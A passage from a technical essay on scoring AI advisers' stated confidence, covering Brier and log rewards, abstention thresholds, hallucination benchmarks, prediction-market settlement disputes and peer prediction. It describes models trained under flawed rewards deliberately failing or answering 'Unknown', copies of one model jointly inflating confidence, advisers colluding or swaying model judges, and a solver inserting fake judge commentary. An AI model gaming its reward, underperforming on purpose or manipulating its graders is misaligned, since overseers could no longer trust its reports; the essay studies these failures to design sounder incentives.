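The reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness minus the Brier penalty, passes with nothing to spare, since right and wrong answers both earn zero at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the third condition. An honest adviser then expects

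*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative for any *p* between zero and 50%. With a fix that is 40% likely to work, the adviser expects −0.08, while an empty file reported at 0% earns zero. If the developer adds the log score to the correctness reward instead, the break-even point is about 65%, and even the adviser with the 60% fix does better to fail on purpose.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with each of these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with two of the sources removed at random.

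| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
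| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With only the Brier penalty, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. With the doubled penalty, it lost more than half of its correct answers on the hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones. By the end of training, a model with an unsafe reward might answer "Unknown" and state a confidence of 0.

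The theory explains why the model gave up on some questions instead of trying a little less on all of them. The honest adviser's expected reward is a convex function of its chance of being right, so the best choice is always either full effort or certain failure. The problem is hard to notice because a model that gives up only on hard questions may still become more accurate overall during training.

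The theory is less good at predicting when models will give up. The model got only about a third of the hard BigMath questions right, well below the break-even point of 50%, but the doubled penalty barely changed its accuracy there. On DeepMath it gave up even on the easy questions, more than half of which it could have answered. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open, but perhaps the model learned a general habit of trying or giving up on each training set, depending on which scored better across that set.

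These results limit one remedy for approval-seeking, which was to give the score more weight. If the adviser also chooses the answer, the developer has to increase the correctness reward along with the Brier penalty. Increasing both makes approval relatively less valuable without rewarding deliberate mistakes.

The guarantee also holds only if someone else chooses the question. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an honest adviser with confidence *p* in its answer has an expected reward of *p*². If it is 60% confident that a change will pass all its tests, it expects 0.36. If it could instead claim that the change will pass at least one test, and were 99% sure of that, it would expect 0.98. A reward based only on confidence and correctness does not depend on how useful the claim is, so the developer or the judge must specify what the adviser has to answer.

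### Rewards that lean towards caution

Many rewards satisfy all three conditions but penalise overstatement and understatement differently. If an adviser is 60% confident, saying either 80% or 40% lowers its expected reward under the Brier penalty by 0.04 compared with saying 60%. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards, the Brier-log hybrid, gives *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. It lowers the same adviser's expected reward by about 0.077 for saying 80% and 0.038 for saying 40%. One of their other rewards penalises understatement more, with reductions of 0.020 for saying 80% and 0.028 for saying 40%.

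They arranged eight such rewards in order, from correctness alone at the overconfident end, through the Brier-based reward in the middle, to the hybrid at the underconfident end. A model that maximised its expected reward perfectly would have no reason to misreport under any of them. But the trained models' confidence tended to follow the order, and those near the overconfident end claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to put its answers in the required format.

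A developer who expects approval to raise an adviser's confidence could therefore choose a reward that favours caution, but this can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the hybrid lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy questions and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. On the other sets, it lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

### When silence is the right answer

Ordinary tests discourage abstaining even when it would be best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still had slightly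 higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model how its answers will score. A right answer earns 1, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). An adviser whose answer is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

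from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The software adviser, at 60%, expects to gain 0.2 by answering at the first threshold and to lose 0.6 at the second, so it should answer in one case and stay silent in the other. If a bad fix does three times as much harm as a good fix does good, this silence is exactly what the judge wants.

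Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The scoring rule also determined whether it was worth having a model answer twice and stay silent if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary accuracy scoring, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.55 with a stated penalty of 1.

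More recent models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

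OpenAI's models guessed much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The firm revised the benchmark in October to remove questions that had become too easy, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with the November ones.

The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, even though Fable answered more questions correctly (68%). These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one and neither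 model changed its behaviour, Fable's score would drop to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45.

A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model abstains at the right times. But the high rates of some of the most knowledgeable models suggest that guessing too much is still a bigger problem for them than abstaining too much.

### From thresholds to a Brier reward

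A threshold works only if the adviser knows it, and different judges may want different ones. The adviser can instead state its confidence *r* and let a program decide whether to pass on the answer, which it does if *r* is at least *t*. To keep the rewards within bounds, let a right answer earn 1, silence *t* and a wrong answer 0. These rewards lead to the same choices as the penalties above. With *x* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

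*rx* + (1 − *r*²)/2.

The first term comes from the thresholds up to *r*, where the program passes on the answer, and the second from the thresholds above *r*, where it stays silent. Doubling the average and subtracting 1 gives

2*rx* − *r*² = *x* − (*r* − *x*)².

Damani and colleagues' reward combines a Brier penalty with a correctness reward, so it trains an adviser for a judge whose threshold is equally likely to take any value.

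Averaging the original penalties without rescaling them gives the Brier-log hybrid, which penalises wrong answers given with certainty more heavily because the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. Tan and colleagues prove that the averaged reward does not favour deliberate errors under any weighting of the thresholds, provided that no weight is negative and the average is finite.

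In training, averaging also worked better than naming a threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a random threshold stated in each prompt. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero and a guess could do no harm.

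They then trained the model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. To measure the benefit, they compared the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged across thresholds, with the ratio when the model answered everything. On a hard set of competition problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the small model's ratio more than doubled, while GPT-5's rose by less than a quarter. On SimpleQA, which was unlike its training questions, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

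Under this arrangement, the adviser always reports its confidence as a number, so it also doesn't have to decide whether to answer. Each judge can ignore answers whose reported confidence falls below the judge's own threshold.

### Silence that protects a score

When an adviser can decline to forecast, the reward for forecasting determines which beliefs the judge hears. Suppose an adviser earns 0.16 minus the Brier penalty for each forecast on a yes-or-no claim, and nothing for silence. If it gives the claim probability *p*, an honest forecast earns 0.16 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 20% or above 80%. An adviser that believes 60% would expect to lose 0.08 by reporting it, so it says nothing. The judge loses a useful estimate, even though the rule is strictly proper for every forecast the adviser makes.

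Human forecasters face the same incentive without any explicit payment. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and whose average is now 0.16, should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. An honest forecast of 55%, for example, is certain to worsen that average, because it scores 0.2025 if the event happens and 0.3025 if it doesn't.

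The simplest remedy is to require a forecast on every question. Where that isn't possible, the developer can treat silence as a forecast of 50%, with its penalty of 0.25. An honest forecast never has a higher expected penalty than that, so an adviser can't improve its expected score by staying silent. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a similar rule for forecasting contests, which would fill in the median of the other forecasts whenever someone skips a question. Damani and colleagues' reward needs no such rule if silence scores zero, because an honest answer has an expected reward of *p*².

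Grading "not enough information" is harder. Tan and colleagues leave open whether an adviser that lacks the evidence should give that answer with full confidence or guess with almost none. If the grader marks "not enough information" as correct too readily, the adviser can earn the maximum reward by claiming ignorance with full confidence.

### Hedging against a bad score

A proper rule makes honesty best for an adviser that cares only about its average score. An adviser that particularly dislikes bad scores will report something closer to 50%. Suppose its payoff is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and that it values a payoff at its square root, a standard way to model risk aversion. If it believes a claim is 90% likely, it chooses *r* to maximise

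0.9√(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.1√(1 − *r*²).

The best report is about 83%. Saying 83% instead of 90% lowers the adviser's payoff from 0.99 to 0.97 if the claim is true, but raises it from 0.19 to 0.31 if the claim is false. An adviser with the same preferences would report about 57.5% if it believed 60%, and about 96% if it believed 99%.

The judge could correct for this kind of hedging more easily than for overstatement meant to clear an approval bar. Each belief leads to a different report, so a judge who knew the adviser's preferences could infer from a report of 83% that the adviser believed 90%. The developer could also remove the incentive to hedge by making the payoff a chance of winning a fixed prize. After an honest report of 90%, the adviser would win with probability 0.99 if its answer was right and 0.19 if it was wrong. However much it valued the prize, it would do best to maximise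 its average chance of winning, which it would do by reporting honestly.

We have little reason to expect trained models to hedge in this way. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, so it doesn't favour safe scores unless the developer transforms the reward, for example by taking its square root. The errors in the training experiments were also mostly towards overconfidence, as with Wang and colleagues' Brier-trained model on science questions.

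None of those experiments tested directly for risk aversion. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model on the ordinary payoff and another on the square root of that payoff. If the theory is right, the second copy's stated confidence should be about 83% where the first's is 90%. Models that are only told the stakes in a prompt are harder to predict, since they may imitate the caution of human forecasters.

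### Prizes for the best forecaster

A prize for the best score instead encourages advisers to report extreme probabilities. Suppose ten advisers all believe that a claim is 60% likely, and the one with the lowest Brier penalty wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all of them report 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 100% instead, it wins whenever the claim is true, which it expects 60% of the time. If the other nine also reported 100%, that adviser would do better to switch to 0%, because it would then be the sole winner whenever the claim was false, which it expects 40% of the time.

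Sempere and Lawsen simulated a less extreme case, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. Distorting a single forecast helped much less when there were about ten questions or more.

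A developer who trains many advisers and keeps the one with the best record is running such a tournament. With few scored claims, the winner may well be an adviser that exaggerated its confidence and was lucky, even if none of them was trying to win. The developer can score more claims or reward each adviser's average score instead of its rank. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. The number of tickets has to rise steeply enough with the score to reward careful work, but if it rises too steeply, advisers again have a reason to exaggerate.

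Contest rules can also go wrong in how they handle time. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier penalty over the period for which a question stayed open. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise won't happen within the year. If it happens, the question closes and the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports *r* for those two weeks and zero afterwards expects a penalty of

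0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*r*²,

which is lowest at about 74%, although the honest report is 10%. The same flaw could affect an adviser that keeps updating its estimate of whether a software release will cause an outage. The remedy is to give the first two weeks the same weight, 2/52, whether or not the event happens. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw, and that its professional forecasters used a platform with a proper rule.

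### Gains from collusion

Several advisers can raise their combined score without any risk by agreeing on what to report. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, by Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, gives an example in which three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 20%, 40% and 60% respectively, and each receives a dollar minus the Brier penalty. If they report honestly, they receive $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 40%, they receive $1.92 if it rains and $2.52 if it doesn't, so either way they have eight cents more to share.

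The gain equals the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, here 0.2² + 0 + 0.2² = 0.08, so forecasters gain more from hiding larger disagreements. Three reports of 40% may give the judge too much confidence in that figure, and nobody can tell from the scores which forecaster was most accurate. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof by Chun and Shachter that every strictly proper scoring rule allows gains of this kind.

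This form of collusion works only if the advisers can share the reward. Otherwise, the forecasters who believe 20% and 60% would each expect to lose 0.04 by moving to 40%. A developer can prevent it by rewarding each adviser only for its own score and giving it no way to transfer reward to the others. Training several advisers on their total score would instead reward them directly for hiding disagreement.

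Scoring advisers against each other can reward copying even without an agreement. Suppose an adviser's score is the average Brier penalty of two others minus its own, and it can see that they have reported 40% and 80%. Even if it knows nothing about the claim, it can gain 0.04 by reporting 60%, whether or not the claim is true. Hudson's joint scoring rule has this weakness with three or more advisers, unless they report without seeing one another's forecasts. With two advisers, copying the other gains nothing.

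Freeman and colleagues also looked for scoring rules that resist collusion. One is strictly proper and gives colluding forecasters no riskless gain, as long as every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. But with five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%, the largest payments could be around 10¹³ times the basic unit. Scaling the payments down would leave almost no difference between what good and bad forecasts earn when the average report is near 50%.

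Their more practical rules base a forecaster's payment partly on whether their report was on the right side of 50% and partly on the score of the group's median report. These rules are safe from collusion whatever the forecasters report, but they give a weaker incentive for honesty. A forecaster earns the same for an exaggerated report as for an honest one if both are on the same side of 50% and the exaggeration doesn't change the median.

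## Who settles the claims, and whether advisers can influence them

All of these rules depend on someone deciding whether each claim was true. An adviser that can influence that decision can raise its score without becoming more honest. Supporters and critics of scoring disagree first about whether there are true answers to score against that the adviser can't influence. Supporters can point to claims such as whether a program passes its tests, where nothing the adviser writes can change the answer. Critics can reply that much of the advice people need most, such as whether a plan is safe, can be judged only by asking another person or model for an opinion.

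### Ways to influence a verdict

Suppose the software adviser's claims go to a settler, a person or model that rules on whether each one was true. The adviser can improve its score without deceiving anyone. If it chooses which claims to submit, it can pick those on which the settler tends to err in its favour. It can also adjust its stated confidence to match a bias it knows the settler has. If the settler approves 70% of changes that have long comments, though only 60% of them work, the adviser lowers its expected Brier penalty by 0.01 by reporting 70% instead of 60% for such changes.

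If a claim is loosely worded, the adviser can argue later about what it meant. "This change works" might mean that it passes the tests or that users stop complaining. 404 Media reported that bettors on Polymarket, a site for betting on events, had staked more than $160 million in 2025 on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. He then appeared at a NATO summit in a tailored jacket. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first settled as yes and then, after a dispute, as no, and people alleged manipulation both times. The final ruling came from UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes. In June 2026, a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace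 bet is stuck*).

People with money at stake may also pressure the settler's sources. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers asked Fabian to change "missile" to "interceptor debris", and someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life. Fabian refused to change the report, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

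Staff can also alter the source that settles a claim. In November 2025, someone at the Institute for the Study of War edited its map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, shortly before a $1.3 million market was settled using that map. The advance had been removed from the map by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute called the edit unauthorised and removed a researcher's name from its website, but did not give a reason for the edit. The institute now marks its map as provisional while staff are editing it.

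Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose only because someone had proposed a result too early. But a low dispute rate among bettors gives little reassurance about trained advisers. A model in training may submit hundreds of thousands of claims, and training will reinforce any habit that tilts verdicts in the model's favour, whether or not anybody intended it.

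### Separating the decision from the score

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice may influence the decision but must not influence the record used to determine payment for that advice. He calls this separation settlement factorization. In his example, a customer wants to move a working computer system and asks several AI providers for plans. A single language model could read the plans, choose one, decide afterwards whether the work succeeded, and set the payments. A provider that had persuaded the model to choose its plan could then persuade it to judge the work a success.

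Della Penna's design first reduces each provider's report to an official record of its claims, forecasts and evidence. The customer can use all of these records to choose a provider, but the provider's payment depends on evidence from outside its own report, such as hidden tests, logs of the work, later audits, or judgments based on other providers' reports. A written explanation follows from the recorded decision and does not separately affect anyone's payment.

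Using one model call to decide and another to evaluate does not by itself prevent a provider from influencing its own score. The provider can still do so if the second call's input includes its report or a summary it wrote. Two calls to the same model may also share biases.

### How much influence honesty can survive

Complete separation may be impossible or too expensive, so we need to know how much influence an adviser can have before it gains by lying. To answer this, Della Penna compares the actual settlement with a reference settlement, which the adviser's report can't affect once the decision has been made. His answer uses four quantities.

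- *m*, the honest margin, is the expected payment that an adviser would lose by misreporting if the reference process settled the claim.
- *D* is the most that the adviser could gain from the decision itself by misreporting.
- *L* is the largest difference that the verdict can make to the payment for a given report. Under the Brier score it is 1, because a report of 100% earns a penalty of either 0 or 1.
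- *ε* is the largest gap, for any report, between the actual and the reference probability of a verdict.

For a given report, a change of *ε* in the probability of a "yes" verdict changes the expected payment by at most *Lε*. In the worst case, the actual settlement lowers the payment for the honest report by *Lε* and raises the payment for the lie by *Lε*. The lie may also gain *D* through the decision. The advantage of honesty is therefore at least

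*m* − *D* − 2*Lε*,

and honesty is sure to pay if *m* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

The software adviser loses 0.1225 by saying 95% when it believes 60%. If it has no stake in the decision, it has nothing to gain from that lie as long as *ε* is below about 0.06 (six percentage points). If approval is worth 0.09 to it, the limit falls to about 1.6 percentage points.

Della Penna defines the margin as the smallest loss over all possible lies. If an adviser can report any number and is scored with the Brier rule, the margin is zero, because a tiny exaggeration loses almost nothing. The condition is more useful when applied to each lie separately, because it then guarantees that the adviser won't misreport by more than √(*D* + 2*Lε*). With no stake in the decision and an *ε* of 0.01, that limit is 14 percentage points.

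This is a worst-case limit, and the gain from influence can be much smaller. In Della Penna's Brier example, an adviser believes that a claim is 50% likely, so an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it reports 50% plus *ε* and its report moves the probability of a "yes" verdict to the same figure, its expected penalty is

(½ + *ε*)(½ − *ε*) = ¼ − *ε*².

An adviser that sees a 50% chance that a claim will be judged true gains *ε*² by shifting that chance by *ε*, which is only 0.01 for a shift of ten percentage points. The gain is small because the expected Brier penalty for an honest report barely changes near 50%. For an adviser that starts at 60%, raising the chance by *ε* gains 0.2*ε* + *ε*², or 0.03 for the same ten points.

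Other payments reach the limit exactly. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. A report above 50% counts as a call of "yes", and any other report counts as a call of "no". If the settler leans towards "yes" by *ε* whatever the adviser says, an honest report of 50% earns ½ − *ε* on average and a report of 51% earns ½ + *ε*. The adviser gains 2*ε* without influencing the settler. If the settler were otherwise fair, moving the verdict would gain *ε* in the same example, so pandering can be twice as profitable as moving the verdict.

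### Why larger payments are not always the answer

If the developer multiplies the score by *c*, both the honest margin and the effect of influence grow in proportion, but the adviser's interest in the decision stays the same. The condition becomes

*c*(*m* − 2*Lε*) > *D*.

Suppose the same lie, with its margin of 0.1225, would gain the adviser 0.5 through the decision. If the adviser can move the verdict by three points, the bracket equals 0.0625, and any multiplier above 8 makes honesty the better choice. If it can move the verdict by seven points, the bracket is negative and no multiplier satisfies the condition. In the coin example, multiplying the payment by ten also multiplies the gain from pandering by ten. A larger multiplier can therefore outweigh the adviser's desire for approval, but it can't make up for too much influence over the verdict. It can't outweigh even the desire for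 approval if the adviser's interest grows with the payment, as it might for a vendor whose contracts grow with the customer's budget.

Prediction markets have the same difficulty, since people can gain more by corrupting the settlement of a larger market. In a March 2025 market with about $7 million in trading, UMA's voters accepted that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, although no qualifying deal existed. That system has no independent check on the vote. Liu and colleagues point out that once the truth is clear, a manipulator can buy bets on the false outcome for almost nothing, then redeem them at full value after corrupting the vote.

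They propose that voters put up deposits large enough that anyone who controlled the vote would have more to lose than to gain. Anyone could appeal a verdict to a second body, which would confiscate the deposits of voters who backed a false one. In a simulation using past markets and their baseline assumption about the cost of checking, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets the protocol accepted. Here the penalty does grow with the temptation to corrupt the vote, but only because the voters can't influence the body that hears the appeal.

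### Audits for claims that are expensive to check

When reliable answers are too expensive to find for every claim, the developer can let a cheap grader settle most claims and audit a random share *q* using the reference process. This reduces the adviser's influence from *ε* to (1 − *q*)*ε*. If the adviser can move the cheap grader's verdict by ten points, 2*Lε* is 0.2 without audits, which exceeds the margin of 0.1225. Auditing more than about 39% of claims restores the guarantee. If an audit costs $100 and the cheap grader costs $1, settling a claim then costs about $39 on average.

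A developer can also drop the cheap grader and score only the audited claims. An adviser with no stake in the decision then does best by being honest, even if the developer audits only 5% of its claims, because unaudited claims don't affect its reward. Dividing each score by the audit rate, as Chen and colleagues do for rarely chosen options, keeps the average advantage of honesty as large as if every claim were audited, but makes the rewards noisier.

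Both versions fail if the adviser can predict or influence which claims are selected, because it could then lie only where an audit was unlikely. A public source of random numbers can prevent this. Audits also require that someone can find the truth with enough work. They suit a code review that takes an expert two days, but they can't reveal the result of a policy that nobody tried, or settle a forecast for 2040 before then.

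### Scoring reports against other reports

When no answer will ever arrive, the developer can score each report against another adviser's report, a method called peer prediction. Its simplest form pays for agreement, which doesn't reward honesty. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two advisers each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. One whose clue says "yes" believes 80%. It expects the other to have seen a "yes" clue with probability

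0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

An honest second adviser will therefore report 80% with probability 0.68 and 20% with probability 0.32, an average of 60.8%. If the first adviser receives a Brier penalty for distance from the second's report, its best report is 60.8% instead of 80%.

The problem shrinks if the other adviser knows more. If it has five such clues, the best report is about 74%, and with ten, about 78%. The main idea of *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) is that a well-informed peer can stand in for the truth, provided that its information is independent of the adviser's.

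In their market, advisers report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. If an adviser moves the forecast from *q* to *r* and the final report is *f*, it earns

*f* ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)).

Most advisers are paid according to how much their forecast improves the log score over the previous forecast, with the final report used in place of the truth. The last few advisers receive a flat fee because too few reports follow theirs.

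An earlier adviser is scored against the final adviser's report. Because the final adviser has seen the earlier report, the earlier adviser might try to mislead it. The earlier adviser has an incentive to exaggerate, because two confident reports that roughly agree score better than two uncertain ones that match exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough independent clues between the two reports will outweigh the lie. By their formula, six later advisers are enough in the example with 80% clues.

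The proof assumes that the advisers are rational, care only about their average payment, and start from the same prior belief. It also assumes that their clues are independent given the truth and that each clue carries at least a minimum of information. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium. In another, everyone repeats the same number whatever they know. Srinivasan and colleagues show that repeating the standing forecast earns nothing in their market, which makes this second equilibrium less attractive, but they had not tested the market on people or models.

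*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on a related shortcut, settling an ordinary prediction market at its own final price. The organisers of one market on whether scientific results would replicate did this when the replications ran late. The market correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of the replications, but its traders had believed that real results would settle their bets. Traders who knew that the final price would settle them would only be trying to guess that price.

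### Copies of one model

Copies of one model break the assumption of independence. If six copies have read the same evidence, the later ones add no new information, so the final report can't correct the first. If a misleading document leads all of them to assign a 95% probability to a false claim, their reports will agree and each will earn a good score.

Models from different companies may not be independent enough either. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B settle the same questions and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between their errors.

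Training creates a further problem, because the proof considers only an adviser that changes its report alone. If copies share their weights, each training update changes all of them together. Suppose a market starts at 50% and the copies' shared evidence supports 60%. If the first copy reports 60% and the others repeat it, their total reward is about 0.02 nats. If they all report 99% instead, it is about 0.64 nats, more than thirty times as much. This can happen without the copies planning or communicating, as long as training favours the behaviour that earns more reward.

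Audits don't have this weakness unless the auditor is another copy. Della Penna notes that peer scoring also fails when one company enters several advisers under different names, because the reports that settle one adviser's score may come from the company's other advisers.

### Paying a crowd for its shared answer

A developer might instead reward every adviser according to the answer they reach together. Della Penna proves that this can weaken incentives as the number of advisers grows. In his example, the answer depends on whether two hidden facts match. Several advisers look into each fact, and each adviser gets an independent clue that is right with the same probability. A shared record combines the majority views on the two facts.

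If an adviser's payment depends only on the shared record and the truth, its own report matters only when the others who looked into the same fact are evenly split. With *k* advisers per fact, *k* being odd, and clues that are right with probability *p*, the honest margin is at most *L* times the probability of that split,

C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*k* − 1)/2),

where C counts the ways to choose half of the other advisers. This probability shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows, so the payments needed to outbid a fixed interest in the decision grow exponentially.

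Della Penna's alternative rewards each adviser for matching the majority of the others who looked into the same fact. The table gives the margins when *L* is 1 and clues are right 80% of the time.

| Advisers per fact | Largest margin, paid on the shared record | Margin, paid for matching the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.475 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.577 |
| 21 | 0.002 | 0.598 |

Shared rewards are weak because each adviser hardly affects the result it is rewarded for. This is true even if someone checks the final answer perfectly, as the first column assumes. A Brier score on each adviser's own report would avoid this problem wherever the truth is known. Where it isn't known, the second column depends on the other advisers being honest and having independent clues. Twenty-one copies with the same clue would again reward one another for the same mistake.

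### How easily text sways a model settler

People are too slow to settle every claim in a training run, so models will probably settle many of them. The models' errors matter even when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 89.3% of questions from Polymarket correctly, while 98.2% of the answers people submitted to UMA were correct.

In Kota's experiment, three models used the same search results to settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a betting exchange, and Kota scored their answers against Kalshi's own rulings. When the models answered separately and their votes were weighted by confidence, they were right 83.4% of the time. When they read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models talking the others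 out of correct answers.

A drop of that size means reading the arguments changed at least 7% of the verdicts. If an adviser could move verdicts by seven points, 2*Lε* would be 0.14 under a Brier score, enough to remove the guarantee against saying 95% when it believes 60%. The comparison is rough because the arguments came from fellow settlers, who were not rewarded for persuading. The three models were also much weaker than the best of 2026, and stronger settlers may be harder to sway.

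Separate votes also had limits. Even three models that were each right only 77% of the time would have reached about 87% by majority vote if their errors had been independent. Kota suggests accepting a verdict only when all three models agree with high confidence, and sending the other questions to people. The models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and those verdicts were right 97.9% of the time. This filter is sensible for honest mistakes, but an adviser in training would have a reason to look for arguments that convince all three models.

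The strongest evidence that training produces such arguments comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment, in which the solver learned to insert fake commentary from the judge. Della Penna adds that model judges can favour text they recognise as their own, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024. An adviser graded by a copy of itself might therefore have an advantage before training begins.

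### Measuring the influence

The quantity to measure is *ε*, and researchers can estimate part of it without knowing any true answers. They would keep the decision and all other evidence fixed, replace the adviser's report with one drawn at random in advance, and compare the verdicts. Della Penna proves that the influence measured against this substitute is at most twice the influence measured against the best possible reference. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of six percentage points near 50%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 verdicts with the real report and as many with the substitute.

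An adviser can also pander to a bias that the settler has whatever it reads. The substitution would not reveal such a bias, and finding it requires testing the settler on claims with known answers. No such test can prove that influence is small, because a report that nobody tried might have swayed the settler more. Della Penna instead limits influence by adding enough randomness to the process that no single report can change the probability of any verdict by more than a fixed factor. However, noise in a single yes-or-no verdict obscures the truth as much as it obscures the adviser's influence. Hiding the report from the settler looks more promising.

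A direct test would train two copies of an adviser on claims about software changes that other people wrote. A model would settle the claims, and both copies would earn a Brier score based on its verdicts. For one copy, the model would read the adviser's explanation, and for the other it would see only the software change. Hidden tests would supply the true answers, for measurement only, and researchers would estimate *ε* before and after training.

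If influence over the first settler stayed below six points after training, supporters would have good reason to extend scores to claims that a model has to judge. If influence rose well above that while the second copy's reports kept tracking the hidden test results, developers could still use model settlers but would have to hide the advisers' arguments from them. If the second copy's reports also drifted from the test results towards the settler's biases, the critics would be right about claims of this kind, and only tests or audits could support an honest score.

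## Whether a scored probability restrains a persuasive argument

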